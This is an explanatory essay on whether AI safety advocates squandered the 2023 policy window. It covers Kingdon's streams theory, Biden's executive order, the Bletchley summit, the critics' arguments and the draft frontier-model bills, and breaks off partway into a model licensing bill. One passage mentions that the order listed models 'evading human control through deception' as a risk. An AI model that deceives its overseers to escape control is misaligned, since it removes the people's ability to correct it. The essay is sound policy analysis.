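# The argument that the AI safety movement squandered its 2023 opening

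## What was the 2023 opening?

The AI safety movement is a loose network of researchers, nonprofits, funders and campaigners who mainly worry that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Until 2023 few politicians paid it much attention. Then OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT became famous, and some of the most respected AI scientists began to warn the public about where the technology was going. Ministers, senators and White House staff now wanted advice from the people who had been worrying for years.

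Critics now argue that these safety advocates wasted their chance by settling for promises and summits when they might have won legislation. Others think they pushed for laws too early and made enemies for little gain. Who is right depends on whether a better course was available at the time, whether advocates could have taken it, and whether it would have changed the result.

### The advocates at the end of 2022

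The movement was tiny. One rough count put the number of people working directly on preventing an AI-related existential catastrophe at about 400 worldwide in late 2022, with a plausible range of 200 to 1,000. Three quarters of them did technical research, which left about a hundred for strategy, governance research and advocacy combined.

The AI safety movement's money came from a few very rich donors. The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) put its spending on harms from future AI models at more than $330 million. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn was another big donor. So was Sam Bankman-Fried, until his cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT came out.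 His arrest on fraud charges embarrassed effective altruism, the charity movement that many safety advocates belonged to.

Some of these donors had also invested in the industry. When former OpenAI employees founded the AI company Anthropic in 2021, Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million, and Moskovitz took part, as AI Business reported in *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. Bankman-Fried led the next round, of $580 million, and Anthropic again listed Tallinn among the investors. These ties gave advocates technical knowledge and personal contacts that few outside groups had, but exposed advocates to suspicion that they spoke for the companies.

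### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and its GPT-4 model on March 14, 2023. On March 22, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No laboratory announced a pause, but the letter put the subject on front pages.

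Three events in May were harder to dismiss. On May 1, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural network research, announced that he had left Google and wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On May 16, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee and suggested requiring developers to get a government license before training or releasing the most capable models. On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement of the movement's central claim, that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

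Britain moved fastest. In April its government announced £100 million for a taskforce on these models. In June it appointed as chair Ian Hogarth, an investor who had just published an essay warning that "God-like AI" might destroy the human race. The same month Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said Britain would host an international summit on AI safety.

On July 21, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing and security. Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned senators that within two or three years AI could enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. In September Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a series of closed-door forums on AI with technology executives and others. That month Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy,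 a company's own rules for which safeguards it must have in place before it continues developing models with dangerous capabilities.

By the autumn the movement had people inside Congress. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, relayed a Politico investigation into more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded. Schumer's three lieutenants on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had such a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had recently unveiled a plan for AI licensing and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Lazzaro saw the fellowships as back-door influence by Silicon Valley, which is a fair worry given the investments, but they also gave the movement access that most causes of its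 size never get.

AI safety groups gained access to lawmakers before they had built the lobbying operations to use it. In October 2023, Matsakis found safety think tanks that were only months or weeks old. One, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, had started in August and had already met two dozen lawmakers, but was still planning its move into formal lobbying. The Center for AI Safety had only recently registered its first federal lobbyist.

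The year's two largest government actions then came within days of each other. On October 30, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. On November 1 and 2, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to a declaration on AI. It acknowledged that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute, a government body to test such models.

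### Kingdon's policy window

Political scientists call a moment like this a policy window, a short period in which a law that otherwise could not pass can. The idea comes from John Kingdon, who studied how health and transport questions reached the US federal government and set out his theory in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984).

Kingdon described policymaking as three parallel and mostly independent processes, or "streams", rather than a sequence in which officials notice a problem, commission options and choose the best. In the problem stream, attention shifts from issue to issue, often after a dramatic event. In the proposal stream, ideas take years to develop, because specialists have to circulate them, cost them, water them down and get used to them. The politics stream consists of the public mood, elections and who holds power. Major change becomes likely when all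 three meet. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) argue in *Multiple streams analysis* that a solution has to exist beforehand, because attention tends to move on before anyone can design one from scratch. In Kingdon's words, successful advocates "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand".

Kingdon listed the main reasons policy windows close. Attention to the original event fades. A first attempt fails and nobody wants to spend more effort on it. Sympathetic officials leave. There may be no workable proposal to adopt. Or people come to feel that they have dealt with the problem, whether or not they have. Any of the voluntary promises made in 2023 could have had that effect.

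Public support alone will not keep a policy window open. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* gives the example of American gun control, where universal background checks had drawn more than 90 percent support in polls without becoming federal law, and public interest generally faded within a month of a mass shooting.

Advocates knew in 2023 that the opening was temporary. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), an October paper from the campaign group Control AI, described a "fleeting window of opportunity". It argued that conditions were good because experts had acknowledged the risk, the public favored regulation, only a few companies could build frontier models, and those models were impressive enough to prompt action but could not yet cause extinction. A year later, Leicht (2024) agreed in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that policy organizations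 had seen a window and worked hard to use it, but judged it too small for their ambitions.

The theory can't settle which of them read the situation better. If no law passes, one person can say that advocates missed the window and another that it was never really open, and both can cite Kingdon. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, concede that scholars have used his terms without agreeing on their meaning. Cairney and Zahariadis note that most windows close before anyone has exploited them, so a missed window is weak evidence of unusual incompetence. The framework also narrows the dispute about 2023 to proposals and politics, since hardly anyone denies that the issue had attention.

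### Promises, orders, statutes and treaties

Governments can act on AI through instruments of very different strength. The weakest is the voluntary commitment, a public promise by a company that no law requires. No regulator enforces the promise itself, so a company that breaks it mainly risks its reputation, although a consumer protection agency might pursue a company that deceived its customers. The company can also rewrite the promise whenever it likes.

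An executive order is a president's binding instruction to federal agencies. It can bind private companies only where Congress has already given the president power over them by law. This limit shaped Biden's order, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

Biden based the order's strongest section on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents make demands of industry for national defense. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful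 cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception, which a year earlier had been mainly a concern of a few hundred specialists.

Companies would have to report:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from attack
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous behavior, and what the company had done in response

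Owners of very large computing clusters would have to report the clusters' location and computing power. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definitions, the reporting rules would also cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Miotti and Wasil wanted governments to forbid private training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of Biden's general reporting threshold.

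Most of the other safety provisions gave tasks to federal agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had 270 days to write testing guidelines. The Energy Department had to build tools for checking whether models could assist with nuclear, chemical or biological threats, and the Commerce Department had to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. In the AGORA database of AI policies, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* classifies the order as applying primarily to government. That understates the reporting duty, which was a real demand on private firms. But the duty only required companies to disclose their test results, not to pass the tests or wait for permission before releasing a model.

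A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office (CounselStack, item ggg). Days later he signed another order directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's (Federal Register, 2025).

A statute is much harder to get and to undo. Both houses of Congress must pass it and the president must sign it, or two thirds of each house must override a veto. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to reach a final vote. But a statute can bind anyone it names, create a regulator, and set penalties that courts will enforce. It lasts until a later Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. States can also pass statutes, unless a federal law overrides them, which is called preemption.

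Treaties reach furthest because they can bind rival countries to the same rule, which is their appeal for a technology that several countries are racing to build. Summit declarations create no such duty. But treaties bind governments, and each government must then impose the rule on its own companies. In the United States, ratification requires the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. No world police force can punish a country that cheats, and countries can usually leave, as they can the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice.

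The table lists what safety advocates could point to at the end of 2023. It leaves out China, where binding rules for public chatbots had applied since August, because those rules dealt mainly with the content of the chatbots' answers.

| What existed by December 2023 | Date | Binding at that point? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments | July 21 | No |
| Anthropic's responsible scaling policy | September 19 | No |
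| Executive Order 14110 | October 30 | Yes for federal agencies; Commerce had until January 28, 2024, to impose the reporting duty on companies |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 1 | No |
| UK and US AI Safety Institutes | Announced in November | No; neither had legal power to make a company submit a model for testing |
| EU AI Act | Negotiators reached a deal on December 8 | Not yet; it entered into force in August 2024 |
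| US federal statute on frontier models | None | – |
| Treaty on frontier models | None | – |

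## What does the charge claim, and who makes it?

Critics of the movement rarely set out their whole argument. Most complain about one thing that they think went wrong in 2023 and leave the rest implied. In full, it runs roughly like this:

1. Binding law on frontier models was attainable in 2023, or advocates could have made it more attainable than it was.
2. Advocates chose weaker instruments, or left undone work that they could have done.
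3. This lowered the chance of binding law, at the time or later.
4. Advocates therefore squandered the opening.

If Congress was never going to pass anything, it hardly matters how advocates spent the year. People tend to skip the charge's third premise, which is that soft measures made a law less likely by using up attention or giving politicians an excuse to stop. Voluntary promises might have been better than nothing, and might even have made a law easier to pass. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* suggests, for example, that a standards body could help by settling who oversees companies' safety practices before any law requires oversight.

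The critics disagree about the second premise. Some think advocates asked for too little, some think they had nothing ready, and others think too few people supported them.

### Too soft

Miotti and Wasil warned against weak measures in October 2023, before the Bletchley summit. They sorted the possible results into three grades. Governments at an "insufficient" summit would endorse voluntary measures and leave companies to govern themselves. At an "adequate" one, they would acknowledge the risk of extinction and agree in principle to limit the training of ever larger models. At an "excellent" one, they would agree on concrete limits. The Bletchley Declaration mentioned catastrophic harm but set no limits, so it fell short of adequate on Miotti and Wasil's scale.

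Their criticism of voluntary commitments focused mostly on responsible scaling policies. They argued that these policies let development continue until testers show that a model is dangerous, whereas a company in nuclear power or another dangerous industry has to show that its plans are safe. The tests of 2023 could not reliably identify dangerous models, because nobody had a complete list of dangerous capabilities and people kept discovering new ones in models that millions already used. A company could also set its policy aside if it decided that a competitor posed an unacceptable risk.

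Miotti and Wasil wanted a single international laboratory to do all training above their proposed computing limit. Companies could train models somewhat below that limit only after convincing a regulator that the models were safe. Under their timetable, the United States or Britain would impose a national cap at once, a second summit would present a treaty six months after Bletchley, and most of the major AI powers would sign it within a year. Miotti had already drafted a treaty.

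So somebody did make the strong demand in time, and drafted treaty text for it. It is unclear whether any government would have agreed. The paper relied on polls, including one in which 82 percent of Americans preferred slowing AI development, but that is much weaker than support for a worldwide ban on better models. The paper also acknowledged that experts did not know how to demonstrate that a dangerous model was safe, so its approval rule would have worked as a second ban until somebody found a way. The second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, produced more voluntary commitments but no treaty.

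Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, also thinks the message was too soft. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) describes urging the drafters of SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for rules with real force. After the bill failed, a friend who had helped write it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and that a milder version might have passed. Soares concluded that politicians had taken it for ordinary regulation of a growing industry, since people who truly expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports. He concedes that the defeat fits both explanations.

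Gabriel Alfour, who designed Control AI's current campaign, has newer evidence. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, Alfour (2026) accuses most policy groups of avoiding the subject of extinction because they wanted to seem respectable. Control AI discussed it openly with more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them backed its campaign for binding regulation. A reader who checked the signatures found that only about 35 came from the 650 members of the House of Commons. The rest came from members of the House of Lords or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Politicians risk little by signing a statement, and the response of British politicians in 2026 is a poor guide to how American politicians would have responded in 2023. Still, the signatures are evidence against the claim that politicians would not listen to such talk at all.

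Some advocates have since decided that binding law is out of reach and now work on guidelines and industry standards. Critics inside the movement call this defeatism, pointing out that the European Union and South Korea have passed AI laws and that China has issued several sets of binding rules. Those examples show that governments can regulate AI, but they don't show that Congress would have done so in 2023.

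### Unprepared

The complaint that advocates were not ready also dates from the time. *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), posted on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the movement's thinking took shape, asked why people who had expected dangerous AI for years were only now discussing how to explain it to everyone else. Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington advocacy group that wrote its own bill. His *Shift resources to advocacy now* (2025) blamed the movement for having about three researchers for every advocate.

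This version of the charge fits Kingdon's theory best, but advocates had a reason for not having a proposal ready. In 2021, Green-Lowe recounts, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy thought there was no consensus on how to respond to advanced AI, or even on whether hastening its development would be good or bad. By 2023 he tentatively favored some policies. It is hard to draft a bill before deciding what it should do. If Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, should have decided sooner, the mistake came before ChatGPT, when nobody knew an opening was coming.

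### Too narrow a base

*We are fighting a shared battle* (2023), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms faced the same opponents, the AI companies, and should build coalitions against them. Few people took up the proposal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade trying to persuade elite institutions, and that sponsoring YouTube creators to reach the public was a change of strategy.

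The movement kept the public out partly on purpose. According to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, advocates feared that publicity would set off a race to build the technology they were afraid of. They had reason to, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which warned of extinction, had helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. But the secrecy also made outsiders suspicious, and when Congress does act, the groups with organized supporters will shape the law. Alex McCoy, who recruits allies on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, calls the movement's attitude "anti-politics".

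Some insiders agreed early on. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts in the field about its strategy, including its mistakes. They complained most about overly theoretical argument and insularity. Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said that outsiders could not easily tell the movement's stated motives from a wish for power. The sample is small, and the experts' complaints about insularity do not show who would have joined if invited. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, towns protesting against data centers and researchers writing about superintelligence.

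The three complaints are also hard to act on together. A coalition that included unions and artists would have wanted protection for jobs and copyright, and might have had little patience for a treaty on computing power. A blunter message about extinction might have put off the same people. Anyone who thinks advocates should have done all of this at once needs to explain how a movement with about a hundred people outside technical research could have managed it.

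### Too early

Anton Leicht, now a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks advocates made nearly the opposite mistake. In December 2024, with SB 1047 vetoed and Trump about to return to office, he asked whether they should have pushed for binding rules so soon.

Leicht first argues that it is hard to regulate dangers that have not appeared yet. To justify strict rules, advocates had to describe vividly what might happen. They usually hedged, but after a short meeting or a newspaper story, people remembered only the frightening scenario. Some decision-makers came to believe that AI-assisted biological weapons were a more urgent threat than the evidence justified. When tests then suggested that the current risk was limited, advocates who had relied on that threat lost credibility. Early rules also bring paperwork and a reputation for blocking innovation right away,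 while their benefit is a future disaster that doesn't happen. Leicht gives no example of an official who stopped listening for this reason, so it is hard to tell how much harm the warnings did.

Leicht also argues that the fights over the AI Act and SB 1047 left the safety movement with unhelpful allies and better-prepared opponents. European safety advocates mainly wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose models. When the whole Act looked likely to fail at the last minute, they helped to rescue it, and so became associated with a broad coalition whose other demands were unpopular with industry and the right. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, and opponents could easily portray the union as protecting its own interests. Some civil society groups suspected that the testing rules suited the biggest AI companies. The bill's opponents mostly kept fighting even after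 its supporters had made substantial concessions. They now know each other and which arguments work, so Leicht expects them to do better next time.

This argument has more evidence behind it, since the opposition to SB 1047 was public and well organized. But companies might have organized against the first costly rule whenever it came. In that case, waiting would have given a fast-growing industry more time to get rich.

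Leicht would have preferred the movement to spend the period on institutions, especially the AI Safety Institutes. Governments founded them with little resistance, and they quickly gained expertise that many sides respected. Their recommendations would be influential once the dangers became more concrete. Partisan politics threatened the American institute, which he blames on its connection with Biden's executive order. He wanted governments to fund these bodies better and write them into law. In the United States, writing them into law takes an act of Congress, so his alternative also needed votes, though for something much cheaper and less controversial than licensing.

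Leicht assumes that AI becomes more dangerous fairly smoothly, so that medium-sized harms alert people before the large ones. He agrees that his view is less persuasive if capabilities jump and no such warning comes. He also grants that people who believed 2023 was the only chance should arguably have pushed harder than they did. His disagreement with Miotti and Wasil is therefore at least as much about how AI will develop as about politics.

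Two months later, Leicht explained in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* why the methods of 2023 had stopped working. Back then, politicians knew they understood little about AI. An expert could teach them the basics and add a warning in the same meeting, which worked especially well on Rishi Sunak. By 2025, many politicians thought they understood the subject, and they could quickly look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047.

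Advocates now needed ordinary political leverage, and they had little. Voters told pollsters that they liked safety rules but cared far more about other things. The issue's association with Biden hurt it with Republicans, yet Democrats did not campaign on it. Some bills pass quietly with support from both parties because nobody finds them worth a fight, but that works only for policies that impose little burden.

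Much of this helps the critics Leicht disagrees with. If experts could make a first impression only once, 2023 offered a chance that no later opening would, so the case for asking for more was stronger. He even traces the lack of public pressure to the movement's early decision to remain an elite one.

Leicht doesn't think a mass movement is the cure, however. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), he predicted that labor, environmental and anti-technology causes would take over such a movement, and that its members would cling to old demands after the technology had changed. If advocates had built a movement around a pause at GPT-4's level, he wrote, its main demand would by then have been basically unworkable. He would prefer separate groups that speak for particular constituencies, such as young people or artists.

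The economist Tyler Cowen had already written the movement off in *The AI Safety Movement Is Dead*, a Bloomberg column from May 2024, and was happy to see its influence wane. In the Irish Times version, *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024), he dated the movement's peak to the pause letter of March 2023. His main evidence was a policy document from Schumer's working group, which favored research funding and staying ahead of China. He also pointed to record stock prices, which he thought unlikely if the end of the world were near.

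Cowen thinks advocates had nothing to squander, because nobody could have engineered complete safety in advance. People did not do that for the printing press or the computer, and instead solved problems as they came up. Miotti and Wasil would answer that this method fails if the first serious problem kills everyone. Stock prices are also weak evidence about the risk of extinction, since an investor who correctly bets on it would not survive to collect. Cowen also declared the movement dead too early, since California's legislature passed SB 1047 that August.

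Landau-Taylor (2025), a harsher critic, thinks activism itself does damage. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, he accuses the movement of speeding up the technology it wanted to slow. If he is right, a louder campaign in 2023 could have made things worse.

### What the two sides believe about AI

Much of this disagreement is about how soon the danger will arrive. Miotti and Wasil cited experts who thought extreme dangers could emerge within two to five years, or by 2028 at the latest. On that schedule, nobody can spend a decade building respected institutions. Leicht worries more that rules written too early will regulate the wrong things, because researchers keep changing how they build and train models.

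Evidence since 2023 has favored those who thought action was urgent. *Have we already lost?* (2026), whose author co-wrote the blog post that introduced responsible scaling policies, noted that the length of software tasks AI could complete had kept growing exponentially, and that nearly full automation of coding by 2028 could not be ruled out. Its author also no longer expected companies to keep voluntary commitments on their own, a significant retreat for someone who had helped design them.

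People also disagree about whether smaller accidents will come before a catastrophe. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, support for nuclear power fell sharply, and many safety rules in other industries followed a disaster. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* urges advocates to prepare plans now for such a moment. In 2024 Leicht thought intermediate harms were likely on many of the paths AI could take, but by February 2025 he was warning that AI "could go well up until it goes really badly". Waiting for an accident makes sense only if the first big one leaves a government able to respond.

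It is also an open question whether policy windows come back. For a while this one seemed to have closed for good. Lawfare noted that leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies said much less about AI's global risks in 2025 than a year earlier. But when ChinaTalk interviewed Leicht in 2026 for *How AI becomes a political crisis*, protests against data centers were spreading and AI felt far more politically important than it had even six months before.

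Attention did return within three years, which makes a failure in 2023 less final than Miotti and Wasil feared. By 2026, though, the politics had changed. Advocates could draw on more public anger, but they also faced organized opponents and had lost their reputation for neutrality.

### Losing and squandering

A movement can choose well and still lose, because its opponents are richer or Congress has other priorities. It squanders a chance only if it passes up something better. Three questions separate the two:

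1. Was an alternative available? A critic should be able to name a particular bill, alliance or demand that was possible in 2023, and say who would have had to agree to it.
2. Was it within advocates' means? They had limited money and staff, and American charities may do only a limited amount of lobbying. Nobody was in charge of the movement either. Miotti and Wasil could publish their demands but could not make other groups adopt them.
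3. Would it have changed the result? Nobody can prove this, so the fair standard is whether it would have noticeably raised the chance of a binding law. To someone who fears extinction, a few percentage points could be worth a great deal. But a critic who has shown only that much should not write as if the law had been there for the taking.

To pass the same test, Leicht needs to show that advocates could have made the institutes durable, and that holding back on binding rules would have left them with fewer enemies.

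All these questions are about what people could have known then. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once we know it. Soares's friend similarly argued that the warm reception of Soares's 2025 book showed that blunt talk about extinction worked in 2025, but not that it would have worked two years earlier.

Hindsight bias can distort judgments of Biden's executive order. When he signed it in October 2023, nobody could know that Trump would win the next election and revoke it. Advocates did know that the election was a year away and that any president can revoke an order. Critics can fairly ask whether they planned for that risk, but it would be unfair to fault them for not predicting the revocation. The bias can also favor the advocates. Because Congress passed no law on frontier models in 2023 or 2024, it is easy to assume that it would not have passed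 one whatever they did.

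## Was there bill text ready while Congress was listening?

Critics say advocates were unprepared, and this is the easiest part of their argument to check because bills and drafts are dated. No safety group seems to have published a complete federal bill on frontier models until spring 2024, about a year after Hinton's warning and Altman's testimony. How much that mattered depends on what a bill contains and who normally writes it.

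### How an idea becomes a bill

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, but anyone can help write one, including interest groups and ordinary citizens, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) report *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution*. A staffer usually works out with the member what the bill should achieve, then asks the Office of the Legislative Counsel to put it into legal language. Each chamber has its own office of nonpartisan lawyers, and the Senate's has about 30 attorneys, according to the CRS report *Office of Legislative Counsel*.

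Attorneys in the Senate Office of the Legislative Counsel find precise wording for a bill, fit it into existing law and look for constitutional problems, as the office's *Legislative Drafting* describes. They don't choose the policy. Under the office's *Office Policies*, archived in 2017, they need to learn what the senator wants in enough detail to write it down, and they put new bills last, after work on bills that are already moving.

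A staffer therefore has to arrive with decisions already made. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Quick Guide to Legislative Drafting* (2012) lists the main decisions: what problem the bill solves, whom it covers, who will run the program, what happens to people who violate it, when it takes effect, and how it relates to existing law.

Nearly every part of a law licensing frontier models is hard to draft. A company has to know before it starts training whether the law covers its model, so the definition probably needs a threshold, such as an amount of computing power. Somebody needs the authority to change the threshold as the technology improves. An agency has to issue the licenses, and it needs staff who can understand the applications. Congress also has to choose between fines, lawsuits and prison for companies that ignore the rules.

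A white paper can list three options for each of these and recommend more research. A member of Congress can't introduce that as a bill, and no court could enforce it. If a staffer sends it to the drafters, the drafters will have to ask which option the member wants.

Some of the answers are hard to find in published sources. Green-Lowe recalled that staffers often asked his group which cabinet department should run its proposed AI office. The National Institute of Standards and Technology seemed like a natural choice, but it doesn't regulate anyone, and its employees told the group they weren't interested in starting. The group eventually decided that the Commerce Department would need a new office.

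### What staffers asked for

In May and June 2023, an advocate who writes under the name Orpheus held about 50 to 70 meetings on AI risk with congressional staffers. Orpheus and hath later discussed the meetings in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*.

Orpheus worked for the Center for AI Safety and had little policy experience. Before going to Washington, Orpheus consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance and found that the vast majority had never talked to a congressional staffer. Most thought the work important but confusing, and one fairly prominent person asked Orpheus not to go. Getting meetings was easy. Orpheus sent a short mass email to technology staffers, and a surprising number replied.

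Few of them laughed at the idea of extinction. Most had no settled opinion about AI and were grateful to meet someone who could explain what a large language model was. Many asked whether Orpheus had draft legislation, often for the licensing system Orpheus was describing.

Orpheus had no bill text ready, but did have a response to a Commerce Department agency's request for comments on AI accountability. The response ran to more than 20 pages and was still unfinished when the meetings began. Halfway through the trip, Orpheus started bringing a one-page summary. In hindsight, Orpheus would have brought a draft bill, because staffers seemed to take visitors with bill text more seriously.

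This is one person's recollection, and Orpheus points out that staffers are supposed to be nice to visitors. Asking for bill text also doesn't commit an office to anything. About a tenth of the offices were considering introducing AI legislation or playing a central part in someone else's. Orpheus counted only about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help with a bill. Still, a bill can be introduced with only one sponsor, and several offices were apparently looking for something to sponsor.

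### What existed, and when

The table sorts the main federal proposals into principles (goals or general recommendations), frameworks (outlines of rules and institutions) and bill text. It includes several bills that required little of frontier developers, because they show what Congress could produce without the safety movement's help.

| Date | Proposal | Form | Main idea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
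| June 2023 | Schumer's SAFE Innovation Framework | Principles, despite the name | Broad goals such as security and accountability |
| June 2023 | National AI Commission Act | Bill text | A commission to recommend regulation |
| July 2023 | *Frontier AI Regulation*, a research paper | Framework | Safety standards, reporting to government, possibly licensing |
| July 2023 | AI and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act | Bill text | A study of whether AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons |
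| September 2023 | Blumenthal-Hawley framework | Framework | Licensing by an independent body |
| November 2023 | AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Bill text | Certification of AI systems in sensitive uses |
| December 2023 | AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Bill text | Disclosure about training data and model limitations |
| April 9, 2024 | Center for AI Policy's model bill | Bill text, no sponsor | Permits for advanced models |
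| April 16, 2024 | Framework from Romney and three other senators | Framework | A license before releasing the largest models |
| May 2024 | Roadmap from Schumer's working group | Principles | Suggestions for congressional committees |
| December 19, 2024 | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Bill text | Government review before release |

*Frontier AI Regulation* was the closest thing the movement had to a common plan in the summer of 2023. Its authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It proposed that developers assess a model's risks before releasing it, let outsiders examine it, and monitor it after release. It discussed licensing as one way to enforce this but, as a policy paper, left the legal drafting to others.

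Congress had plenty of other AI bills. Anna Lenhart, a policy fellow at George Washington University, kept a running list called *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)* (Lenhart, 2023). By late October it included bills on AI-generated political advertisements, labels for impersonations, task forces and government reports. Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham had introduced a bill that included a licensing office, but the licenses were for dominant technology platforms, not AI models. Lenhart called the overall approach "scattered" and complained that Schumer's framework lacked concrete policies.

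In 2023, members of Congress had bill text for studying AI and for regulating some of its uses, but nobody had given them text for licensing frontier models.

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, came closest to asking for bill text. They led the Senate subcommittee that had heard Altman in May, and in September they published a short outline of an AI law. According to Blumenthal's office, the law would require companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)", or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body. To get a license, they would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment and reporting accidents. The body could audit them, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules.

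The senators also wanted a right to sue AI companies for harm, tighter export controls, watermarks on deepfakes and protections for children. This breadth probably helped the framework appeal to both parties.

Blumenthal and Hawley left many drafting questions open. They gave GPT-4 as an example of a "sophisticated" model but didn't define the term. They set no computing threshold, penalties or starting date, and left unclear whether a company would need a license before training a model or only before releasing it. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, noted that somebody still had to define the key elements of a licensing system.

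Blumenthal hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). In October, the Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) urged lawmakers to turn the framework's licensing plan into law. But Hawley and Blumenthal introduced no licensing bill before that Congress ended in January 2025.

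Ready bill text was most likely to make a difference here. Blumenthal and Hawley, senators from opposite parties, had publicly endorsed licensing and wanted a bill within months. Blumenthal also had a fellow from the movement's network in his office. But the two senators had introduced a bill in June to deny generative AI companies the legal immunity that websites have for what their users post, so they could get text written when they knew what they wanted. Licensing may have stalled because they had not agreed on the details, or because they did not think it could pass. An outside draft would have helped with the first problem but not much with the second.

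### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

Green-Lowe's group tried to supply bill text. According to *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*, the group had met more than 50 staffers while still preparing its bill. It announced the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act on April 9, 2024. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) invited congressional offices to use all or part of the bill. By then the group had held around 80 meetings on Capitol Hill, but no member had agreed to sponsor the bill.

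The bill sorted AI systems into four levels of concern:

- **Low:** at first, any system whose final training run used fewer than 10^24 computing operations. These faced no restrictions.
- **Medium:** systems above that line that did not qualify for a higher level. Developers had to register their training plans and test the system every month. If it scored 80 percent on any of several listed benchmarks, they had to stop training and report it.
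- **High:** systems with a capability that could pose a major security risk, or systems at or near the frontier. These needed permits.
- **Extremely high:** a level that the regulator would define within a year of the bill's passage, with rules for deployment due within 30 months.

A developer of a high-concern system would need separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the model's weights and deployment. To train a model, it would have to state the greatest capabilities it intended the model to have, explain why they were safe, and predict how they would develop during training. It would also need a plan, including a possible halt, in case the prediction was wrong. Makers of specialized tools, such as weather forecasting or fraud detection systems, could use a form of less than two pages.

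A new Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration would run all this, led by a presidential nominee confirmed by the Senate. Its senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years. Randomly chosen panels of three officials would decide on applications within 60 days, and companies could appeal within the agency and then to the courts.

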